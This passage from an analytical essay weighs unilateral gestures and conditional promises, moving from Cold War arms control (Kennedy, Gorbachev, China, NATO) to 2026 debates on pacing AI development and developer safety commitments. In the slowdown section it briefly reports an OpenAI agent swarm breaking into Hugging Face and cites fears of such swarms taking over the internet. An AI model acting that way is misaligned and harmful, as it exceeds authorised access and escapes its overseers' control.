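The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months "the Kennedy experiment" and treated them as a real-world test of ideas like Osgood's. In his account, the gestures lowered tension, which made agreement possible. He also thought the experiment ended because it was working too well. The Soviet government began to make offers of its own, and Washington had to answer them or spoil the new mood. By autumn, West Germany and other allies were objecting more and more bitterly, an election year was approaching, and the administration no longer wanted to take further steps.

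There are several reasons to doubt that the suspension caused the treaty. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow on a test ban. The Soviet Union had been asking for a ban for years, and Horowitz's 1965 critique, *Unilateral Initiatives*, credits Moscow with urging it first. Kennedy and Khrushchev had been through the Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier, which gave each a reason to want a settlement whatever the other said in public. The negotiators also avoided their longest-running dispute, over inspections to detect underground explosions, by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

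It is also doubtful that Kennedy was consciously following GRIT. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. Bidgood found the book listed twice in the guide to Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The White House evidently received the book, but that doesn't show that Kennedy read or acted on it.

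The order of events fits Etzioni's account, but it would look much the same if two governments that already wanted a deal had used public gestures to prepare their allies and legislatures for it. The speech probably made agreement quicker and easier, but nobody can say with confidence that the treaty would have failed without it.

The suspension also required very little of the United States, which had finished its last series of atmospheric tests in November 1962. The Soviet Union had finished its own that December, so neither country was testing in the atmosphere when Kennedy made the promise. As with Russia's offer on New START, the other side could meet the condition without changing what it was doing.

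### Gorbachev's moratorium

Gorbachev asked for much more when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, because the United States could join him only by halting an active testing programme. He also persisted, as Osgood had advised. Bidgood and Revill record that he extended the moratorium in January, May and August 1986 and in January 1987. The United States never joined, and carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months without Soviet tests. Gorbachev gave up the moratorium after an American test in February 1987.

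Past experience was one reason for the refusal. Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Jack Matlock, who worked on Soviet affairs in Ronald Reagan's White House, recalled that many officials were determined "never to be taken in again", and they distrusted any test moratorium without a means of checking it.

The timing was also bad. Reagan was in the middle of a large programme of new nuclear weapons that he had started in 1981, while the Soviet programme had slowed down. Some American officials believed that Moscow had carried out unusually many tests just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their testing and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. Officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. They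 had some grounds, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit discussed how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons and weapons in space.

Gorbachev's way of announcing the moratorium made matters worse. He wrote to Reagan privately on 28 July 1985 and went public the next day. In Matlock's view, Soviet leaders typically did this when they expected no agreement, and others in the administration called it a "grandstand call". The Americans did much the same, hurrying out an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, which a White House spokesman announced to reporters just before Gorbachev's announcement. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

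A more courteous approach might not have changed the result. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing nuclear weapons for as long as it relied on them for its security. If he meant that, Washington was in Deadlock, preferring continued testing by both sides to a joint halt, as in the disarmament talks of 1955. Greater trust in Gorbachev would then not have produced a joint halt.

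The moratorium did seem to help in the longer run. Between July 1986 and July 1987, American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva to discuss testing, and that September the two governments agreed to open full negotiations. In 1988 they visited each other's test sites and carried out a Joint Verification Experiment. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think that Gorbachev's initiative helped by putting limits on testing back on the agenda. They also cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who argued that Soviet persistence despite American resistance began to wear down Western suspicion.

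Still, this progress was closer to what Reagan wanted than to what Gorbachev wanted. Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, before Gorbachev took office, and his administration sought better checks on the two old treaties, not an end to testing. The Soviet Union gained a better reputation and a working relationship from 19 months of restraint, but it didn't get the United States to stop testing.

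Bidgood and Revill draw practical advice from this and two other cases. A government hoping for a response should tell the other side about its step privately before announcing it publicly, and should act when both are at a similar stage in modernizing their weapons. It should also choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. This last point conflicts with GRIT as Bunn describes it, in which each step is small and the initiator can undo it without major loss. A step that is easy to undo protects the side taking it, but gives the other side little reason to believe anything has changed.

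The conflict is less serious if the initiator would willingly make the sacrifice anyway. A government that thinks it would be better off without a weapon can give it up permanently and lose nothing if nobody follows. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons that he meant to carry out whatever Moscow did, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. Gorbachev's moratorium would have been a poor candidate for a first step if the Soviet military had badly needed to resume testing, and a good one if, as Reagan believed, it had nothing left to test. But in the second case Washington would have learned very little from the moratorium.

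### The slowdown statements of 2026

In the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies began to argue for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Employees published a letter calling for it at the end of July. Around the same time, news emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun attributed the following weeks' political escalation to the letter and the break-in. The employees could not commit their companies to anything, but they presumably made it easier for a chief executive to raise the subject.

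In September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

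Without waiting for anyone else, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety promises. But he proposed that slowing down happen through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and later between governments. He argued that this would let developers take more time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

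Anthropic's commitment therefore went further than an offer to follow but did not, on its own, slow the company down. It could still be useful preparation for a slowdown, because rivals have little reason to trust a promise of restraint that they can't check. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. States that can't see what their own companies are doing can't prove to each other that those companies are holding back, so neither can make a believable promise, even if both want restraint.

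Under the RAND model, a first step also seems more likely to lead to lasting restraint if it comes early. Restraint lasts only if a state that cheats expects to suffer for it later, and less time remains for punishment as AGI comes to seem close. In the 24-month example above, a rival that cheats in month 3 faces almost two years of renewed racing, while one that cheats in month 23 faces a single month.

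Amodei got a quick answer on the part that was easiest to match when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also bring in embedded evaluators. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal within 48 hours, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. As in 1963, the first exchange of gestures was fast and required little of the participants. Nobody announced a slower schedule for training models.

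The governments whose help Amodei needed were less receptive. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reported that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours and rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. There was little sign of restraint in China either, where ChinaTalk described two leading developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, as still "turning the crank".

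A columnist in The New Indian Express also pointed to a tension in Amodei's plan. He wanted the United States to slow down and to widen its lead over China through tighter controls on chips. The columnist compared this with a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Under some conditions in the model, both sides want to pause but fear being cheated, and a first step can help. Under others, the leader pauses while the trailing side speeds up, so a first step gives the trailing side a chance to catch up. In the model, the trailing side changes its mind when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it is short of chips.

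### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

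Antitrust law treats a first step and an offer to follow differently. A company that slows down by itself has agreed with nobody, whereas "We will slow down if you do" sounds more like an invitation to make an agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon booklets, over what it considered an invitation to collude. The company's chief executive had told analysts on an open call how Valassis would price its product depending on what its only rival did.

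A court may well treat a promise about the safety of AI models differently from a promise about the price of coupons, but subscribers could argue that a slower pace gives them a worse product for the same money. A company is legally safest if it acts alone and says nothing about its rivals, which means leaving out the explicit invitation that Osgood thought a first step needed.

### Should a company stop alone?

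Companies can stop for a while without anyone else's agreement. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The pause was a precaution about one model, not an attempt to get rivals to stop. Rodriguez thinks no company wants to slow down first, because each week of delay gives its competitors a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model.

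That autumn, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone argued about whether a company should stop developing it even if others continued. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against doing so in a post called *Against SURA*, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to his definition, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, SURA holds that companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. It also holds that their worried employees, including those who work on safety, should resign, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, carry on.

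Alexander supports a pause that everyone joins. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten), an exasperated supporter of a joint pause argues with an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral one. In *Against SURA* he calls the global pause Plan A and considers it the best option, but he doubts it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes how Plan C would work. The companies that care most about alignment (making AI act in line with human values) would build the largest lead they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they would agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it right before less careful companies catch up.

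If the careful companies stop now, or lose their most safety-minded staff, they can't carry out Plan C. The least careful developers would then reach the dangerous stage first. Alexander estimates the overall risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90 percent chance of working. For someone who accepts those estimates, improving the odds of an unlikely global pause isn't worth giving up the fallback.

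Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the ways things could go well involve something like Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks Alexander is judging an extreme version of SURA, in which everyone who cares stops at once, rather than one more resignation or one more company calling for a halt. He thinks people who leave and explain why do raise awareness, and he expects reasonable steps of this kind to help on balance even if the world ends up with Plan C. He also rejects the argument that building something dangerous is acceptable because somebody else would build it otherwise.

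Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. If Habryka is right, a company loses little by giving up Plan C, but if Alexander's 90 percent figure is right, stopping alone could mean giving up a good chance of safety. Mowshowitz is very uncertain, and the evidence from arms control can't settle the question.

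Buterin's objection concerns how Plan C looks to everyone else. He argues that in practice it amounts to the openly nationalist case for winning the race, since under both, the people who consider themselves the good side build powerful AI first. He would prefer a rule that makes the world better if everybody follows it. Plan C also depends on a conditional commitment that is very hard to believe. The careful companies promise to pause later, at a moment they choose, and until then they behave exactly like companies that never intend to pause. A rival in China or elsewhere has no reason to slow down because of that promise, and may well speed up.

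In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended an option between SURA and Plan C. One leading company would announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and offer to adapt and strengthen that definition with others over time. It would move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if the pause didn't lead others to pause.

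Irving's plan resembles the two-month step in the example above. It limits what the company loses if nobody follows, and it keeps the company and its safety researchers in the field, which addresses much of Alexander's worry about the fallback. It is also a more informative signal than Amodei's embedded evaluators, because a company that stops training gives up something its competitors want. Osgood, by contrast, told the initiator to persist for a long time without a response. Gorbachev's 19-month moratorium slowly won over some sceptics, but few AI companies could wait that long. However, a rival that knows the pause will be short may wait for it to end.

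A company gives up less by promising to pause its training runs if others do than by pausing alone, but Irving disputes that it would therefore be readier to make the promise. Unlike pausing alone, keeping the promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

Hassabis's answer at Davos suggests that a loose promise is easy to get. Irving's argument is stronger for a promise precise enough that a company would have to act on it, which must specify which rivals have to stop, what they have to stop doing and how anyone would know. His plan doesn't avoid these questions entirely, because the company must eventually decide whether others have followed or whether it should resume training. But by then it has already stopped, and its rivals have had a real pause to respond to while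 the evidence comes in.

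## Writing the condition

The wording of a condition affects how much reason the addressee has to change its conduct and how easily the maker can get out of the promise later.

Suppose the addressee loses k by meeting the condition and gains v if the maker carries out the promised act. Let q be the chance that the maker acts if the addressee complies, and r the chance that it acts even if the addressee doesn't comply. Complying is worthwhile only if (q − r) × v is greater than k. If v is 10 and k is 4, q must exceed r by more than 0.4. A clear condition might make q 0.8 and r 0.1, which is enough. A vague one might make q 0.5 and r 0.3, because the addressee could comply and get nothing, or do nothing and the maker might still judge the condition met. Complying would then raise the addressee's expected gain by 2, which is less than the 4 it loses.

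### What the drafter has to choose

A condition can concern the addressee's conduct or the state of the world. If the addressee can't affect whether the condition is met, q and r are equal and the promise gives it no reason to change its conduct, though the promise may still help it plan. Most AI safety frameworks use conditions of this kind, because they depend on what the developer's own model can do. A condition on the addressee's conduct gives it a reason to act, but also gives the maker a ready excuse, since a rival is nearly always doing something ambiguous.

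Some conditions on conduct are still beyond the addressee's power. No single rival could satisfy Hassabis's requirement that the whole world agree to a pause, so none has a reason to start. The *contingent contract* guide from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation draws a related distinction between contingencies, which depend on unknown future events, and conditions, which are entirely within the parties' control. Many conditions in arms control and AI fall in between, because the addressee controls part of what it must deliver and needs allies, competitors or a legislature for the rest. The maker can then blame the addressee for failing at something it could not have done alone.

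The drafter can also choose whether to set a numerical condition or leave it to judgement. If a government promises to follow once its rival has 1,000 missiles or fewer, the rival knows when it has done enough, and everyone can see if the government then goes back on its word. But the rival can stop at 1,000 missiles and spend the savings on bombers. MacLeod (2000), in *Complexity and Contract*, found a similar trade-off in ordinary contracts. Spelling out each contingency is efficient when the work is simple, but subjective evaluation is more efficient when it is complex. Complexity is a respectable reason to leave a condition vague, but the reason may also be strategic. *Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (2014) identifies circumstances in which the party offering a contract might leave out even terms that cost nothing to verify.

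A numerical threshold can be ambiguous too. In February 2026 Anthropic set one at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These are different because researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast. In April the company specified the first meaning (Anthropic, 2026).

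Joining several conditions with "and" gives the maker more grounds for not carrying out the commitment. An addressee with an 80 percent chance of satisfying the maker on each of three independent conditions has about a 51 percent chance of satisfying it on all three. Joining them with "or" helps the addressee, which can choose the condition that is easiest to meet.

If the condition has no deadline, the addressee can keep putting off a decision, and the maker never has to admit that its offer has failed. A deadline puts pressure on both, but the addressee may use the time before it to find out whether the maker will act when it arrives.

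### Betting on different forecasts

In business, people often write conditional terms because they disagree about what will happen. A contingent contract lets them bet on the outcome instead of arguing about it. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* gives the example of a builder who insists that a room addition will take two months and a customer who doubts it. They could agree on a 5 percent bonus if the builder finishes on time and a 5 percent penalty if not.

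Suppose a $100,000 job carries a $5,000 bonus for finishing on time and a $5,000 penalty for finishing late. The builder puts the chance of finishing on time at 90 percent, and the customer puts it at 40 percent. The builder expects to gain 0.9 × $5,000 − 0.1 × $5,000, or $4,000, from the clause, and the customer expects to gain 0.6 × $5,000 − 0.4 × $5,000, or $1,000. Both will sign because each expects to gain, though their estimates can't both be right. A builder who privately expected to be late would refuse, so the clause also helps to expose a bluff.

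A conditional commitment works as a bet only if both parties can observe the outcome and the loser has to pay. A non-binding commitment never meets the second requirement, because the signer can rewrite the policy later. The sceptics who Karnofsky hoped would sign if-then commitments therefore risk little by signing, and their signatures reveal little about what they expect to happen or what they would do if it did.

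The outcome is also often hard to observe, as with a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. Harvard professor Guhan Subramanian, whom the Program on Negotiation cites, warns that the other party to such a bet may have better information. In AI, the party making the commitment usually knows more, because it has studied the unreleased model and the addressee has not.

### China's offer of 1982

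At a special session of the United Nations General Assembly on 11 June 1982, China's foreign minister, Huang Hua, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, and to cut all types of their nuclear weapons and delivery systems by 50 percent. Once they had done so, he said, China would be ready to join all other nuclear states in halting development and production, and in reducing and ultimately destroying their weapons (United Nations, 1982). The plan became known as "three stops and one reduction". *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie Endowment book, describes it as part of China's first concrete package of disarmament proposals. People often overlook the first item in that package, an agreement among all nuclear states not to use nuclear weapons.

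The offer is less precise than its number suggests, because Huang gave no baseline or deadline. At the same meeting, Ireland's prime minister put the number of nuclear warheads at some 40,000, while the Philippine delegate put the superpowers' arsenals at around 50,000. Half could therefore have meant 20,000 or 25,000. The condition had four parts joined by "and", and neither superpower could satisfy it alone. Since China promised to join "all other nuclear States", Britain and France could arguably hold up its commitment too. The later cuts would follow "an agreed scale and procedure", but nobody had yet agreed on either.

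The superpowers also had little to gain, because a country with a few hundred warheads was asking two countries with tens of thousands to halve their arsenals first.

By the autumn of 1985, a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons no longer looked far-fetched. Gorbachev had proposed one, and he and Reagan endorsed the principle at their Geneva summit in November. A Hoover Press book says an aide later urged Gorbachev to renew the proposal. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autumn, China asked the superpowers for drastic reductions but did not repeat its old figure as the condition. *First Committee's disarmament debate* reports the Chinese delegation as saying that the superpowers could still destroy the world several times over even if they halved their arsenals.

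Later Chinese statements were no more precise. In 2012 a Chinese official called for "drastic reductions" by the United States and Russia, with other nuclear states joining talks "when conditions are ripe" (The Moscow Times, 2012). By 2020 the two countries had about 8,100 warheads between them, some 80 percent below even the lower of the two figures from the 1982 meeting. In January 2025, Beijing still asked them to "further reduce" their arsenals before it would take part (AFP, 2025). A more recent reply, quoted in The Hill, was that asking China to join them was "neither reasonable nor realistic".

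China may have changed its terms. A Cold War assessment, *China and Nuclear Arms Control*, held that Beijing did not expect the United Nations to approve its disarmament proposal. Before the 1982 session, the CIA's *China at the UN* predicted that Beijing would use it to set itself apart from the superpowers and win favour in the Third World. A condition that the superpowers were unlikely to meet suited that purpose, because China could take credit for the offer without carrying it out. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still recalls that other countries received the proposals well. When the United States later raised the possibility of deep reductions with China, China's response gave other countries "good reason to doubt China's sincerity", in the view of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Counterproductive Response on New START*.

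Circumstances may also have changed. In 1982 a treaty still tightly limited American and Soviet missile defences. Reagan announced his missile shield the following year, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. Only about 20 Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States in the late 1990s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China, Nuclear Weapons, and Arms Control*, so even a modest defence might have stopped most of them. The study put the 1999 stockpiles at 22,500 warheads for Russia, 12,070 for the United States and 400 for China. Halving the American stockpile would still have left it about 15 times as large as China's.

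Missile defence explains China's caution since the late 1990s better than it explains the change of wording in 1985. China's stated reason in 1985 was that the superpowers would still have far too many weapons, but Huang had already complained of "overkill and over-saturation" in the speech that offered the 50 percent figure. He also said in that speech, as a general principle, that other states should join once the superpowers had cut back "substantially", so China could drop the number without contradicting the principle. China can also correctly say that the superpowers never met the original condition, because they never stopped improving their weapons.

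### NATO's dual-track decision

On 12 December 1979, NATO's foreign and defence ministers decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles). They were responding mainly to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with several warheads that was more accurate than its predecessors. They also supported an American offer to negotiate limits on such weapons, which is why people call the decision "dual-track". At the end of the NATO (1979) communiqué, they promised to examine NATO's missile requirements "in the light of concrete results reached through negotiations".

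The communiqué gives no starting date for the deployment, but German History in Documents gives it as 1983 and summarizes the condition as a halt to SS-20 deployments by then. That is simpler than what the ministers wrote. They wanted verifiable limits that gave both sides equal ceilings and equal rights, beginning with land-based missiles. They didn't specify how few SS-20s would be enough, or how far NATO would reduce its own deployment in return. Moscow knew the size and date of the deployment it would face without an agreement, but NATO would judge for itself whether an agreement was good enough.

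The superpowers could ignore China's offer without consequence, but if Moscow ignored NATO's offer, NATO would deploy its missiles. This gave Moscow a strong reason to negotiate before 1983, but also a reason to encourage opposition in Western Europe, where large protest movements might stop the deployment without any Soviet concession.

NATO's wording was loose enough to allow very different American positions. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and older medium-range missiles. In the summer of 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe, with no Pershing IIs, but neither capital accepted it. Because NATO had never defined an acceptable result, Washington could turn it down without going back on the 1979 decision. In March 1983 Reagan said he would accept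 equal numbers above zero. Moscow wanted no new American missiles at all, while keeping enough of its own to match the British and French forces. Deployment began in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

In 1979 the ministers could agree on "concrete results" without settling what the phrase meant. A more precise condition might have prevented any decision. Time's *NATO* reported that Belgium and the Netherlands were unwilling to commit themselves but said they might accept missiles if disarmament talks made no progress.

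The Netherlands later wrote its own, much tighter condition. In June 1984 its government announced that it would accept 48 cruise missiles if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s on 1 November 1985. Moscow could prevent the deployment by itself, and the date of the count was fixed. In October 1985 Gorbachev announced that only 243 were on alert in the European zone, but the Dutch figure covered SS-20s everywhere. NATO counted 441, and the Dutch government went ahead. The two sides still disagreed about what to count, but the Dutch had left themselves much less room to change their minds.

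In December 1985, NATO confirmed that it would continue its five-year deployment of 572 missiles unless an accord was reached, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Stick With Missile Plans*. Two years later, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The deployment gave Washington something to trade, but Gorbachev's willingness to accept cuts that his predecessors had refused probably mattered at least as much.

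### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains an early competitor-contingent commitment, a promise that depends on what rival developers do or can do. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

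OpenAI's trigger specifies a probability and a time period, but it is still hard to check. OpenAI would have to judge whether the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was ahead, and then estimate its chance of success. Nobody can observe that chance, so the rival might sincerely put it at 70 percent while OpenAI sincerely put it at 30. The rival's later success would not prove that its chance had been above half two years earlier.

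In principle, the clause rewards a careful rival with OpenAI's help. But the rival can't know how careful it must be or whether OpenAI would ever admit to being behind, so the chance of getting help is probably too small to influence it. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, when the company was competing hard with Google DeepMind and Anthropic and had never announced that a rival met the condition. Anyone who plans to rely on the promise now should look for a recent restatement of it.

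### Anthropic's thresholds, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model would need the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) compared this threshold with early ones from OpenAI and Google and found that all left a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI, for example, had written of "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training.

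The first version was more definite about testing. Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months, and it listed placeholder tasks for testing their ability to act autonomously. The tests also had to leave a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, relied less on tests specified in advance. It required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. The case had to cover the most likely routes to catastrophe, tests showing that the model lacked the necessary skills, evidence that the testers had drawn out its full abilities, and a forecast of how much it might improve before the next round of testing.

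Anthropic explained the change partly by its experience in the first year. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with others it thought better, and run some tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict capabilities that precisely. It judged that all of this had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. The new version extended the testing interval to six months.

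An affirmative case can be stricter than a fixed test. A model passes a fixed test if the test fails to detect a dangerous ability. Under version 2.0, however, a model needed stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough from the threshold. Partly for that reason, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

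Critics thought the new wording was too vague. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management, called the update a step backwards because it replaced measurable thresholds with qualitative descriptions. Anthropic's review partly supports the complaint. Because the company had promised to test every three months, it could report that it was three days late, but an outsider has no comparable way to show that an argument about a model's safety is inadequate.

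Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in early 2025, had proposed a way to reduce the vagueness without fixing every test in advance. A developer would pair each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers could then base their cheaper tests on skills that the full task requires. If a model passed the limit eval, the developer should assume the model might well be dangerous, because no harder practical test would remain.

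Anthropic revised its policy twice more before the ASL-3 decision. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split the threshold for AI research in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Version 2.2, on 14 May, kept the condition but changed what Anthropic promised to do once it was met. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and a revised footnote now excluded sophisticated insiders more generally. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it reduced the company's obligations about a week before Anthropic announced that it was applying the standard.

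The judgements did not get easier as the models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed the lower AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month, the company wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it could not yet specify in advance, in great detail, which tests would decide whether a model had passed a threshold. It also conceded that developers might disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

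## What happens when the maker judges its own condition

NATO decided for itself whether the talks of the early 1980s had produced "concrete results", and OpenAI would have decided whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to AGI. When the maker is the only judge, it may fail to do what it promised because it weighed the evidence honestly and got it wrong. It may also know that the addressee has complied and deny it because acting would be against its interests. The addressee often can't tell a mistake from a pretext, so it doesn't know whether to be patient, which is sensible after a mistake but encourages a maker that is looking for excuses.

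### Pretexts

Employers face the same temptation when they promise discretionary bonuses. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes a firm that wants its workers to be cooperative, innovative and dependable. No court could measure those qualities, so the firm promises a bonus to workers it judges to have shown them. A firm that doesn't care about its reputation will say that everyone performed badly and keep the money. In the paper's model, which follows one that Clive Bull published in 1987, a firm keeps its word only because workers who feel cheated will stop making extra effort.

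A simplified version of this reasoning shows when a self-judged promise will hold. Let C be what the maker loses by keeping the promise, and V what it gains in each later period if others trust it. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the maker gives to the next period compared with the present one. A maker that loses others' trust for good loses δV in the next period, δ²V in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to δV/(1 − δ). Finally, let q now stand for the chance that others notice a false judgement. The maker does at least as well by keeping the promise only if

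C ≤ qδV/(1 − δ)

Suppose C is 10, V is 2 and δ is 0.9. Trust is then worth 0.9 × 2/0.1, or 18. If others are certain to notice a false judgement, the maker loses 18 by cheating and 10 by acting, so it keeps the promise. If the chance that they notice is 50 percent, the expected loss from cheating falls to 9 and the maker breaks the promise. The maker keeps the promise when q, the chance that others notice, is above about 56 percent. A vague condition lowers q, because outsiders can't easily show that the maker has judged it falsely.

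Larger promises are harder to believe. With q at one half, the maker in the example would keep a promise that meant giving up 8 but not one that meant giving up 10. Baker and colleagues similarly find that bonuses must be small enough that the firm has no reason to withhold them. A less patient maker also has less reason to keep its word. If δ is 0.8 instead of 0.9, trust is worth only 8, and the maker breaks the promise even if everyone will notice. A government facing an election or a company running out of money may well be that impatient.

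V also depends on what the maker would have without trust. Baker and colleagues show that if a firm can write a good enough contract based on objective measures, such as units produced, no discretionary bonus will work. The firm can fall back on the objective contract, so it has little to lose when workers stop believing its promises. A state's fallback might be an inspected treaty or a larger arsenal. If a better fallback halves V in the example, trust is worth 9 and the promise fails even when q is 1. Better objective measures can also have the opposite effect, when they make the whole relationship more valuable and so give the firm more reason to protect it.

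The inequality simplifies by treating the loss of trust as total and permanent, although governments often go on dealing with states that have deceived them. It also assumes that others notice a false judgement at once or never, that C and V don't change, and that whoever bears C also benefits from V. But a president in the last year of a term may suffer the political damage of acting and leave the benefits to a successor.

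It also assumes that nobody wrongly accuses a maker that has kept its word. If outsiders do this with probability f, keeping its word protects the maker less, and q − f roughly replaces q. With q at 0.8 and f at 0.3, the maker in the example would break its promise. The addressee may not know V either. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a party whose alternatives only it knows. If that party has the bargaining power, it has a reason to pretend its alternatives are poor, gain the other side's trust, and then break its promise.

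In Baker and colleagues' model, the worker sees the quality of the work as clearly as the firm does. Two articles from 2003 deal with a harder case, in which only the evaluator knows what it has concluded. Jonathan Levin showed that the evaluator can't be allowed to gain from a bad report, or it would always give one. In his solution, a bad report ends the relationship, which hurts both sides. MacLeod found that workers who feel cheated need some way to punish the firm.

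Some firms avoid the problem by fixing the total bonus pool in advance, so that whatever one worker doesn't get goes to the others and the firm saves nothing by judging them harshly. Arms control has no obvious equivalent. A government that declares a rival's conduct unsatisfactory usually gets to keep the weapons it had promised to give up.

### Honest mistakes

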